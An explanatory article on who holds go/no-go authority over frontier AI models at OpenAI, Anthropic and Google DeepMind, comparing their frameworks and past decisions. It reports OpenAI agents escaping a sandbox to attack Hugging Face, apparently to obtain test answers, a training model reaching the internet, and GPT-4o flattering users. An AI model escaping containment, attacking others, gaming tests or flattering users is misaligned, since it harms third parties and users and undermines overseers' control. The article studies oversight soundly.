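# One accountable officer or a safety committee: who should decide whether a frontier AI model goes ahead

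## The decision to release or hold back a model, and the ways to share it out

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. Companies that build these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, repeatedly face a go/no-go decision about whether a model is safe enough for the next stage, which could be further training, use by the company's own staff or public release. A company can give this decision to an accountable officer, one named person who makes it and answers for it. It can also bring in a safety committee, a standing group that may advise on the decision, veto it or make it.

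The question took its present form in late 2023, when Anthropic gave a role in these decisions to an officer and OpenAI gave one to a group. Anthropic created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) along with the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling catastrophic risks from its models, which took effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). On 18 December, OpenAI announced a Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group that reviews safety evidence, in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The two arrangements differ less than their titles suggest, because both involve the chief executive. Anthropic's officer approves decisions jointly with the chief executive, while OpenAI's group advises the chief executive, who has the final say.

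### What a developer decides

A model can do harm well before its release, which is the most visible go/no-go decision. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in-house got past their sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

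Keeping a model in the research stage also requires a decision. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued in September 2026 that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model tries things and earns rewards for success. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those the aviation and nuclear industries use.

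Developers have stopped or postponed training before. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI paused one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer and kept its largest planned run on hold. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. A second halt followed in September, after a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and reached the internet. It lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

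Internal use can give a model far more access than it had in research, before any customer has seen it. During research, OpenAI keeps its frontier models off the live internet. Once staff start working with a model, IT之家 reports, they can give it access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack, code and internal infrastructure.

A developer can release a model only to customers it has vetted, release it to everyone but limit its riskier abilities to those customers, or hold it back altogether, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up. A developer can still withdraw a released model that runs on its own servers, but it can't withdraw one after publishing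 the weights, the numbers that make up the model, because anyone may have a copy.

### Thresholds, safeguards and residual risk

Developers can't test directly for a catastrophe, so they test for the abilities that would make one possible. A capability threshold describes, in advance, an ability that would call for extra protection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, and Critical if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, while one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it. The framework is concerned with harms on the scale of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars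 in damage.

Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level, in cybersecurity. The company's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, explained that this means the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Safeguards are measures meant to prevent a model's abilities from causing harm. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and ban the users responsible, or limit access to people it trusts. If the model might cause harm on its own initiative, the developer can restrict its permissions and have a second AI system monitor what it does. All of these safeguards can fail, so some risk always remains after they are in place. This is called residual risk. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the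 Frontier, Part 2* that the risks can't be eliminated, but argues that the right choices can make them very small. Whoever decides to proceed therefore accepts some residual risk, and somebody needs the authority to accept or refuse it.

Under the rules OpenAI (2023) adopted, staff scored a model's risk from low to critical, once without safeguards and once with them. The company could release a model only if its score with safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below. The 2025 version has no low or medium grade. The decision depends on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the rules set no numerical threshold for what is sufficient.

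Developers also have to use judgement earlier, when they work out whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research. In the same announcement, it admitted that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, to avoid relying on those assessments alone. It matters who reads the test results, because two careful people can look at the same ones and disagree about whether to go ahead.

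### Five powers

"Who decides?" sounds like one question, but a person or group can have any of five different powers over a go/no-go decision.

| Power | What its holder can do | What happens if the holder does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To supply evidence | Test the model and report the results | Others decide knowing less |
| To recommend | Advise for or against | The decider goes ahead without advice, unless the rule requires it |
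| To block | Stop a model, but not send it forward | Depends on whether the rule asks for an objection or for consent |
| To decide | Send the model forward or hold it back | The model waits, unless the rule has a default |
| To reverse | Overturn a decision that someone else has made | The decision stands |

A safety committee can hold any of several powers over a decision. Suppose a school is planning a winter hike and has a safety committee of parents and teachers. The committee might only check the forecast and the state of the path, and report what it finds. It might advise the head teacher against the trip. The school might require the committee's signature before any bus leaves, so that the committee could block the trip but not order it. The committee might decide by vote whether the trip goes ahead. Or the head might approve the trip and the committee might later call it off. The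 same people could be on the committee in every case, so a parent who hears only that the school has a safety committee learns very little about what it can do.

OpenAI's original framework kept most of these powers apart. Under it, a Preparedness team ran the tests and wrote the reports, the SAG assessed the reports and made recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decided, and the board of directors could reverse the decision. The SAG could not block a decision. The framework explicitly allowed leadership to decide without the group's participation, so that the group could not "filibuster".

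The power to block a model is narrower than the power to decide whether it goes ahead. For example, under Amodei's proposals for legislation, as Mathur describes them, regulators could forbid a commercial release, or stop training and internal deployment, where they judged the risk unacceptable, but they could not order a company to release anything.

The wording of a blocking power determines what happens when the committee fails to act. If a model proceeds unless the committee objects, a committee that never meets lets every model through. A rule that requires the committee's consent is fail-closed, meaning that nothing proceeds when the decider is absent, the post is vacant or the process breaks down. A power to reverse a decision lacks this protection because the model may already be in use while the board is still reviewing it.

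Supplying evidence seems the most modest of the five roles, and its value depends on what the supplier is allowed to see. In November 2026 OpenAI named four outside organisations whose staff would work with it as "embedded assessors". Two months earlier its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators access like that of an employee. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a complaint by Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, one of the four, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that no standards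 for such work exist yet. That may be fair for a new programme, but the company still controls much of what its assessors can find out.

### Doing the work, answering for it and being liable

People use "responsible" for three different things, and a rule that uses the word without saying which one it means will cause trouble later.

The engineers who run the tests and build the safeguards are responsible in the sense that they do the work. The answerable person, by contrast, has to explain why the model went ahead, defend the residual risk the company accepted, and face the consequences if the judgement was poor. A chief executive can be answerable for a release without having run any of the tests. She can even delegate the decision, but she still has to account for having delegated it. A committee can be answerable too, though sharing the duty may weaken each member's sense of it (psychologists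 call this diffusion of responsibility).

Legal liability depends on whom a court or regulator can reach, and that will often be the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI over its safety record in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has yet tested these claims, but if the state wins, the judgment will fall on OpenAI whether one officer or a committee approved the work.

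Companies have begun to document their legal compliance separately. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework has separate headings for deciding whether a risk is acceptable and for allocating responsibility for managing risk. That is sensible, because a company can comply with the law without making clear to its staff who is accountable for a particular decision. Naming an accountable officer also does not make that person legally liable.

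### Why stopping and proceeding need not take the same authority

A developer can get a go/no-go decision wrong in two ways. It can approve a model it should have held back (a false go), or hold back a model that was safe enough to proceed (a false stop).

Mistakenly releasing a model and mistakenly holding one back do different kinds of damage. OpenAI most closely tracks dangers whose harms would be immediate or have no feasible remedy, so the damage from a mistaken release may be permanent. Mistakenly holding a model back mostly causes delay, and the developer can correct the error by releasing the model later. But Mathur reports Amodei's view that a six-week delay is substantial when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Holding a model back also denies its benefits to the people it could have helped, including those who would have used it to find and fix security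 flaws. In 2023, OpenAI described pausing as a last resort, though a potentially necessary one.

Wrongly releasing a model and wrongly holding one back are both hard to recognise afterwards. A wrong release may lead to a public incident, but it may also lead to none, and then everyone mistakes luck for good judgement. A wrong decision to hold back leaves even less evidence, because nobody finds out what the model would have done in the world. It is therefore difficult to judge either an officer or a committee by results alone.

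Since the consequences differ, a company can let many people stop a model but only a few approve one. OpenAI does something like this with individual research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that a job using AI agents needs an approved safety case to run, but a monitoring system that detects a problem can have it shut off within 35 seconds.

Giving more people the power to stop a training run leads to more mistaken stops. How much harm these do depends largely on how quickly someone can reverse them. If an engineer halts a run on a Friday night because of what turns out to be a faulty sensor, and a named person can restart it on Saturday morning, the company loses a few hours. If nobody is sure who may restart it, the engineer will hesitate to halt a run next time. Lifting a stop is itself a go/no-go decision, and whoever makes it accepts the remaining risk. A rule that lets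 ten people halt a run but only one executive restart it gives that executive most of the power over the run, and the rule should make that explicit.

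## Finding out who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In a safety framework, a developer explains how it will handle severe risks from its models. Most of the document covers capability thresholds and safeguards. The rule on who makes the go/no-go decision may take up a single page near the back, as it does in OpenAI's framework. That page is worth reading closely, because one verb can determine whether a safety committee advises on the decision or makes it.

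### How to read a safety framework

The first step is to check that the text is current. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February and July 2026, and some of the changes affected who holds which power. A company may also have more than one relevant document. OpenAI has both a Preparedness Framework and a Frontier Governance Framework, which is its legal compliance document. The Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a deployment.

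Then look for the answers to six questions:

1. Who makes the final decision, and does the rule cover further training and internal use as well as release?
2. Who appoints the people who advise the decider, and who can remove them?
3. Can the decider act against the advice, or without asking for it?
4. Who can reverse the decision, and do they hear of it before the model proceeds or afterwards?
5. What happens in an emergency, when a post is vacant, or when two deciders disagree?
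6. Who can change the rule?

Sentences that don't say who acts need particular care. OpenAI writes in its legal document that where the residual risk is acceptable, a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use". Readers have to go to Appendix B to find out who approves it.

If a framework doesn't answer one of the questions, the entry should be "not specified", because the company may have an internal rule that it hasn't published. Company law isn't enough to fill such gaps. A board of directors can usually overrule a chief executive whatever the framework contains, but it can't make much use of that power if nobody has to tell it about a release in time.

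### OpenAI: one executive decides and a group advises

Appendix B of OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework assigns go/no-go decisions to "OpenAI Leadership", which it defines as a single person, either the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. This person makes all final decisions and accepts any residual risk. OpenAI therefore has an accountable officer, although it doesn't use the term.

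The SAG is made up of leaders from different parts of OpenAI. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints members for one-year terms, can reappoint them, and chooses the chair. The short terms are meant to bring in fresh perspectives. They also mean that when a member gives unwelcome advice, the person who received it decides whether to reappoint them.

The chair makes any final decisions the group needs. Appendix B has no voting rule and no requirement to pass a minority view on to the chief executive. If the members are split over a model, the recommendation the chief executive receives may therefore be the chair's judgement alone.

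OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews a model in two stages. Staff first send it a report on what the model can do, and the group either decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or asks for deeper testing. If it has crossed one, staff compile a second report on how the model could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and recommend improvements. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still addressing the risk.

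The chief executive or designate can reject any of these recommendations. They can also decide without the SAG taking part, since the 2025 version kept the 2023 provision that the SAG cannot "filibuster".

The SAG does have the final say on some earlier questions. It approves the threat models, which are the company's accounts of how a particular ability could lead to severe harm. It also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. Suppose a team has improved an existing model and regards the change as minor. If the SAG agrees that the framework doesn't apply, the new version needs no review under it, including of whether the safeguards are good enough. The SAG therefore has considerable control over which releases are scrutinized, even though it only advises on the releases themselves. Appendix B leaves it unclear whether the chief executive can also act without the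 group on these earlier questions.

The rule is clearer for deployment, which includes important AI agents that only OpenAI's own staff use, than for training. If OpenAI expects a model to pose a severe risk during development, it selects a point in training at which to apply the framework. The chief executive's authority over "all final decisions" presumably covers training too, but most of the SAG's listed duties concern deployments. OpenAI has called for safety documentation before frontier training runs continue, and said it was working on a framework to codify these practices. Readers of that framework can look for the name or title of the person who signs off the documentation.

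Appendix B has a fast track for severe risks that develop quickly. OpenAI can ask the SAG to process a report urgently, and the chair should coordinate with the chief executive or designate on an immediate response. The provision sets no deadline and doesn't settle whether the model keeps running in the meantime. If the chief executive is absent and hasn't already designated someone, the appendix names nobody to act for him.

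OpenAI did include one rule that stops development by default. If a model reaches the Critical level, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The weakness of this rule is that OpenAI itself writes the standard it must meet to resume.

The sixth question has a similar answer. The SAG reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the usual process. The chief executive or designate, who is bound by the framework, therefore makes the final decision on changing it, subject to the board.

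### What OpenAI's board can do

OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC). In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said that the committee was formed in May 2024 and that it oversees major model releases. At first it made recommendations on critical safety decisions. In September 2024, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that it would become an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist. The SSC belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company.

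OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and Safety and Security Committee (SSC) are easy to confuse because their names are similar. The chief executive appoints the SAG and receives its advice, while the SSC is part of the board, which oversees the chief executive.

Under Appendix B, the SSC can look into the company's processes, review decisions and demand reports. Only the full board can reverse a decision or order a different course, which it may do "where necessary". OpenAI doesn't commit in the appendix to informing the SSC before a release, so on this text alone a reversal could come too late to stop it.

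The SSC gained a stronger power in October 2025, when OpenAI changed its corporate structure and gave undertakings to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Under those undertakings, the committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. This goes beyond Appendix B because the committee can act without waiting for the full board and is not limited to checking whether management applied the thresholds correctly.

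The SSC can still only block a release, so if it doesn't act, the release can go ahead. The framework's Appendix B is six months older than the undertakings, so anyone who reads only the framework will underestimate the SSC's power. Anyone relying on that power should check its exact wording in the undertakings, including what information the committee must receive and when.

A third body, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. This subsidiary provides OpenAI's most capable models in the EU. OpenAI doesn't say whether the board could keep a model off the European market after the chief executive had approved it.

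These arrangements may change. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the most concrete part of the announcement concerned new monitoring, which adds about 20% to computing costs. This changes the safeguards but doesn't show whether the chief executive will still make the final decision.

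It is unclear whether OpenAI has published the rewritten framework. In the 2025 version, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but on 1 September, two weeks after announcing the rewrite, it placed Astra at that level under the Preparedness Framework. In early November, the three newest items on OpenAI's *Safety* news page were about a tool for stopping AI workloads, a cybersecurity model and protections for teenagers, though OpenAI could have published a new framework elsewhere.

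OpenAI's description of 18 November broadly matches the old division of roles. The SSC oversees OpenAI's risk determinations, which "may be" reviewed with the SAG. That is weaker than Appendix B, which makes the SAG responsible for reviewing every deployment the framework covers. One verb in a public summary is weak evidence of a change, but it is worth checking whether the new rules use the same wording when they come out.

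### Anthropic: two people approve together

At Anthropic, the decision centres on a Risk Report, which describes the dangers of the company's models, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. Anthropic's experts write the report, colleagues criticise it, and it then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) for approval. Under version 3.4 of the policy, in force since 8 July 2026, these two "make the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. This looks like a two-key rule, under which a model proceeds only if both approve.

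Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each model release. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks, but the policy sets out the joint approval procedure only for the Risk Reports. The RSO's duties include approving relevant development and deployment decisions, so such a model presumably needs the RSO's approval too. The policy is less clear about whether the chief executive must also sign, though a major release without his approval is hard to imagine.

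When Anthropic starts using a model internally between reports, its policy requires the next report to discuss how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable in light of anything learned since. This review may improve later decisions, but it comes too late to prevent a mistaken decision to go ahead.

The policy doesn't specify what happens if the chief executive and the RSO disagree. It has no tie-break, no referral to the board and no statement that the model is held back in the meantime. The cautious reading is that a model can't proceed until both approve it. But the wording could also mean that the two discuss it until one of them gives way.

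The effect of a refusal by Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) depends on the RSO's position in the company. Anthropic describes the RSO as a designated member of staff but doesn't specify who appoints the RSO, for how long, or who can remove them. If the chief executive can replace the RSO, requiring both of their approvals is a weaker check than it appears. But the RSO also makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, and could use that authority to rule that a model needs both approvals. That ruling would stand unless someone more senior objected.

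Anthropic promises to maintain the post of Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), but its policy names no deputy and has no emergency procedure. Read strictly, the policy makes joint approval impossible while the post is empty, so any decision that requires it would have to wait. That would be more reassuring if Anthropic had written it down. The company could also fill the post overnight with someone who hadn't read the report.

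Anthropic's chief executive and RSO normally make the decision before informing the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), an independent body that elects part of the board. They must promptly share their decision, the report and the internal criticism of it with both bodies. This keeps the board and the trust well informed, but the policy doesn't expressly allow either to reverse the decision.

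The rule has one important exception, which applies when what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a model adds little danger because rival models already pose much the same risk. A developer may be right about its own model, but if every developer accepts the argument, nobody reduces the overall risk. In these cases the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, which makes this part of the rule fail-closed.

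The words "major role" are a problem because the policy doesn't specify who judges whether a comparison with rivals plays one. If the company considers the industry-wide risk high and relies even partly on such a comparison, the report must analyze Anthropic's competitors and the benefits of continuing, but only a major role triggers the extra approvals. The RSO interprets the policy, so the judgment probably falls to the RSO, one of the two people who could otherwise approve the report without the board.

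OpenAI has a comparable provision that doesn't require this extra approval. If another company releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other company. These conditions limit what OpenAI can do but, unlike Anthropic's rule, they don't add a decision-maker when competition puts the most pressure on the executives' judgement.

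The standard the two executives apply has also changed. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic now explains in a Risk Report whether the benefits justify the risks. Weighing a model's benefits to the world against its dangers leaves much more room for judgement than checking it against a list of required safeguards, so the chief executive and the RSO have gained discretion, although their titles haven't changed.

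Some of the policy's other checks apply to the evidence. Since April 2026 the LTBT has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. A review is compulsory when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and Anthropic has cut important information from the public version. The chief executive, the RSO, the board and the LTBT can each trigger this compulsory review by judging that the cut information is important.

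Anthropic's outside reviewers can publish their disagreement but can't stop a model. The company sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days, so their criticism may arrive after the decision. A separate outside review, roughly once a year, checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

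Anthropic makes it harder than OpenAI does for executives to change the rule that binds them. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, but they can't adopt them without the board's approval. The board consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust before approving a change, but the trust can't block it.

### Google DeepMind: councils approve, and no one person is named

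Google DeepMind has relied on standing councils for approval. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* required a response plan when test results suggested that a model might be close to a dangerous capability level. The plan needed review and approval by governance bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. If a model had reached a dangerous level, the company also could not release it generally until the appropriate body judged its safety case adequate.

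This gives a council more power than OpenAI's SAG has, because release depends on the council's consent. Google DeepMind is therefore the closest of the three companies to having a safety committee that decides. But the framework gives only a list of examples, so an outsider can't tell which council must approve a given model, or whether a model that raised both a weapons risk and a risk of escaping human control would need approval from one council or two.

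In 2025 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, led the AGI Safety Council. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a vice-president, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. All three are identifiable senior people, but chairing a council is not the same as making its decisions, and the framework didn't name any one person as the decider. It also didn't specify how a council resolves a split or whether a chief executive can overrule it. Those two points determine whether a council decides or only advises.

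Google DeepMind revised the framework in September 2025, extending its safety-case reviews to some large-scale internal uses. Because the framework can change, the 2025 arrangements are a starting point, and anyone judging the company today should apply the six questions to the version now in force.

### The three arrangements compared

At OpenAI, a single executive decides whether each model goes ahead, though it is the company people are most likely to cite as an example of decision by committee, because two of its bodies have "safety" in their names. The SAG advises the executive, who appoints its members and can act without it. The SSC can stop a release but doesn't decide on each model. Anthropic isn't a clear example of decision by a single officer either, since the RSO shares the decision with the chief executive and in one situation needs the consent of two further bodies. The table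 gives the published rules, which may differ from what the companies do in practice.

| Question | OpenAI (framework of April 2025, undertakings of October 2025) | Anthropic (policy of July 2026) | Google DeepMind (framework of February 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who makes the go/no-go decision? | The chief executive or a designate | The chief executive and the RSO jointly; the board and the LTBT must also approve when comparison with rivals' risks plays a major role | A council approves the response plan and the safety case; no one person named |
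| Who appoints the advisers or the second approver? | The chief executive or designate appoints the SAG and its chair | Not specified for the RSO | Not specified for the councils |
| Can the decider bypass them? | Yes, by rejecting the SAG's advice or acting without it | Not on a strict reading, since both must approve | Release at a dangerous capability level needs a council's approval; an override is not specified |
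| Who can reverse or stop the decision? | The board can reverse it; the SSC can halt a release | No express power; the board and the LTBT receive the decision afterwards | Not specified |
| What happens in a disagreement? | The chief executive or designate prevails over the SAG; the chair settles the SAG's own position | Not specified | Not specified |
| What happens in an emergency or vacancy? | Fast track to the SAG; no stand-in named if the chief executive has designated nobody | Not specified | Not specified |
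| Who can change the rule? | The chief executive or designate, after a recommendation from the SAG and subject to the board | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the RSO and after consulting the LTBT | Not specified |

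## Checking the written rules against decisions already made

The written rules describe how go/no-go decisions should be made. Six episodes from 2022 to 2026 give some evidence of what happens in practice. The questions for each are who had authority on paper, who decided, what advice is on record, and how much an outsider can verify. The evidence varies a lot in quality. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of some decisions, while the details of others come from former staff, journalists' unnamed sources or allegations that no court has tested.

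### The joint Deployment Safety Board, 2022–23

In 2022 Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and was building OpenAI's models into its own products, including the Bing search engine. The two companies had a joint safety committee, the Deployment Safety Board. In October 2023 OpenAI said the board's role was to approve decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain level of capability, such as GPT-4, which implies that those releases needed the board's consent. But OpenAI said this about a year after the disputed events, and the rules that applied in 2022 aren't public.

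The best-known dispute concerns a test in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing there in 2022, and that some OpenAI staff believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4 (*OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*, June 2024). Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft didn't have the safety board's approval. He also said the board did nothing to stop the wider launch once it learned of the tests.

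Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he acknowledged that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. He said the safety board hadn't reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later. Microsoft has therefore confirmed that a model reached users before the board had reviewed it, but the claim that the board failed to act afterwards still depends on Kokotajlo's second-hand account.

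OpenAI's directors apparently learned of the test by chance. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal (*The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI*, March 2025) that an employee told one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor the company's president, Greg Brockman, had mentioned it in the meeting.

Hagey also described two disputes over joint board reviews. In the winter of 2022, as OpenAI's directors considered three contentious additions to GPT-4, Altman told them the joint board had approved all three. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one. Later, Altman reportedly told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department considered a review of GPT-4 Turbo unnecessary. When she checked with the company's top lawyer, he said he had not told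 Altman that.

These are reported claims, and some of the people involved had fallen out with Altman. Toner voted to dismiss him in November 2023. In 2024 she said publicly that he had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, who by then chaired the board, responded by citing an outside law firm's review, which had found that the earlier board did not dismiss Altman over concerns about product safety or security. That finding concerns the directors' reasons for dismissing him and doesn't establish whether the joint board had approved the three features.

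The joint board's minutes could probably settle the matter quickly, but they aren't public. If the reports are right, the committee could withhold consent, but this power failed twice. Microsoft was able to start a test in India without the committee's approval. In the dispute over the GPT-4 features, the directors relied on the chief executive to tell them what the committee had approved, and found the discrepancy only because one of them asked for documents.

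### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The evidence is much better for an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because OpenAI published a review of its mistake. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to do something rash. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

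The review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, describes what OpenAI's staff knew before the release. The update had done well in the usual tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of OpenAI's launch tests measured. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than concerns its testers couldn't quantify, and released the update. It later described this as the wrong call.

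In November 2025, Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that users of the new version were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. They also reported that the doubts came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. If their report is right, the favourable evidence partly measured the problem, since people may return more often to a chatbot that flatters them.

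It is less clear who had authority over this release. OpenAI had published its revised Preparedness Framework ten days earlier, but it covers severe harms in areas such as biological weapons and hacking. Sycophancy wasn't among its tracked risks, so the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) probably had no duty to consider it. In the review, OpenAI wrote that "we" decided to launch and named no individual, so outsiders can't tell who overruled the testers' doubts.

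OpenAI changed its launch process afterwards. It promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. It also promised to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good. This makes it easier for a tester's hunch to count, but OpenAI didn't specify who would judge whether a hunch was serious enough to stop a launch.

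This case doesn't support either form over the other, because OpenAI hasn't explained how the people involved reached the decision. A committee that included the testers might have given their doubts more weight, or it might have outvoted them. An accountable officer might have taken the warning seriously, knowing they would have to explain any failure, or might have trusted the user data instead.

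### Claude Opus 4 under Anthropic's joint-approval rule, May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Its Responsible Scaling Policy at the time sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels and required Level 3 for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4's safeguards included AI classifiers that detect and block dangerous exchanges about such weapons, and more than a hundred security controls to make the model's weights harder to steal.

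Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold. In one trial, people drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. The company decided it could no longer rule out the danger as it had for previous models, and it announced the new safeguards as precautionary and provisional.

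The policy then in force, version 2.2, gave the decision to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who was then Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and Anthropic's chief science officer. It required them to share their decision and the feedback on it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Under the 2026 version they can normally share these afterwards.

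As far as an outsider can tell, Anthropic followed its rule. It published the policy, the test results and a report on the new safeguards, and the outcome was what the policy called for. But it didn't publish the internal feedback given to the two approvers, so outsiders don't know whether either had doubts. Joint approval matters most when one approver wants to proceed and the other refuses. No such disagreement is known here, so this release can't show whether an RSO could resist a chief executive.

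Eight days before the release, Anthropic amended the policy so that Level 3 security no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the weights. The change made the standard easier to meet just before the company had to meet it. The policy required the board to approve such changes, which is some protection. Outsiders can check the dates and the wording, but they can't check whether the coming release was the reason for the change.

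### The Hugging Face breach, July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face arose from a test, not from a decision to release a model. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, one of them unreleased, in an isolated environment. The agents reached the internet and, according to the state's lawsuit, about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Hugging Face's finding that the intruders reached five customer datasets and were apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

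A review before release would have come too late, because the go/no-go decision that mattered was whether to run this evaluation, on these models, in this environment. The models being tested had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's released products. OpenAI has since tested what would have happened under the product safeguards and believes they would have prevented the attack.

OpenAI's monitoring also didn't cover the model that escaped. The company had concentrated on monitoring internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work. It acknowledged in August that it didn't monitor every training run or every use of a model with tools. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

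The August post doesn't identify who decided which work to monitor. Perhaps someone chose wrongly, or perhaps no one was responsible for the choice. The 2025 framework wouldn't have helped much, because it requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. If neither model had reached that level, OpenAI could have fully complied with its published framework and still run the test without anyone formally accepting the residual risk.

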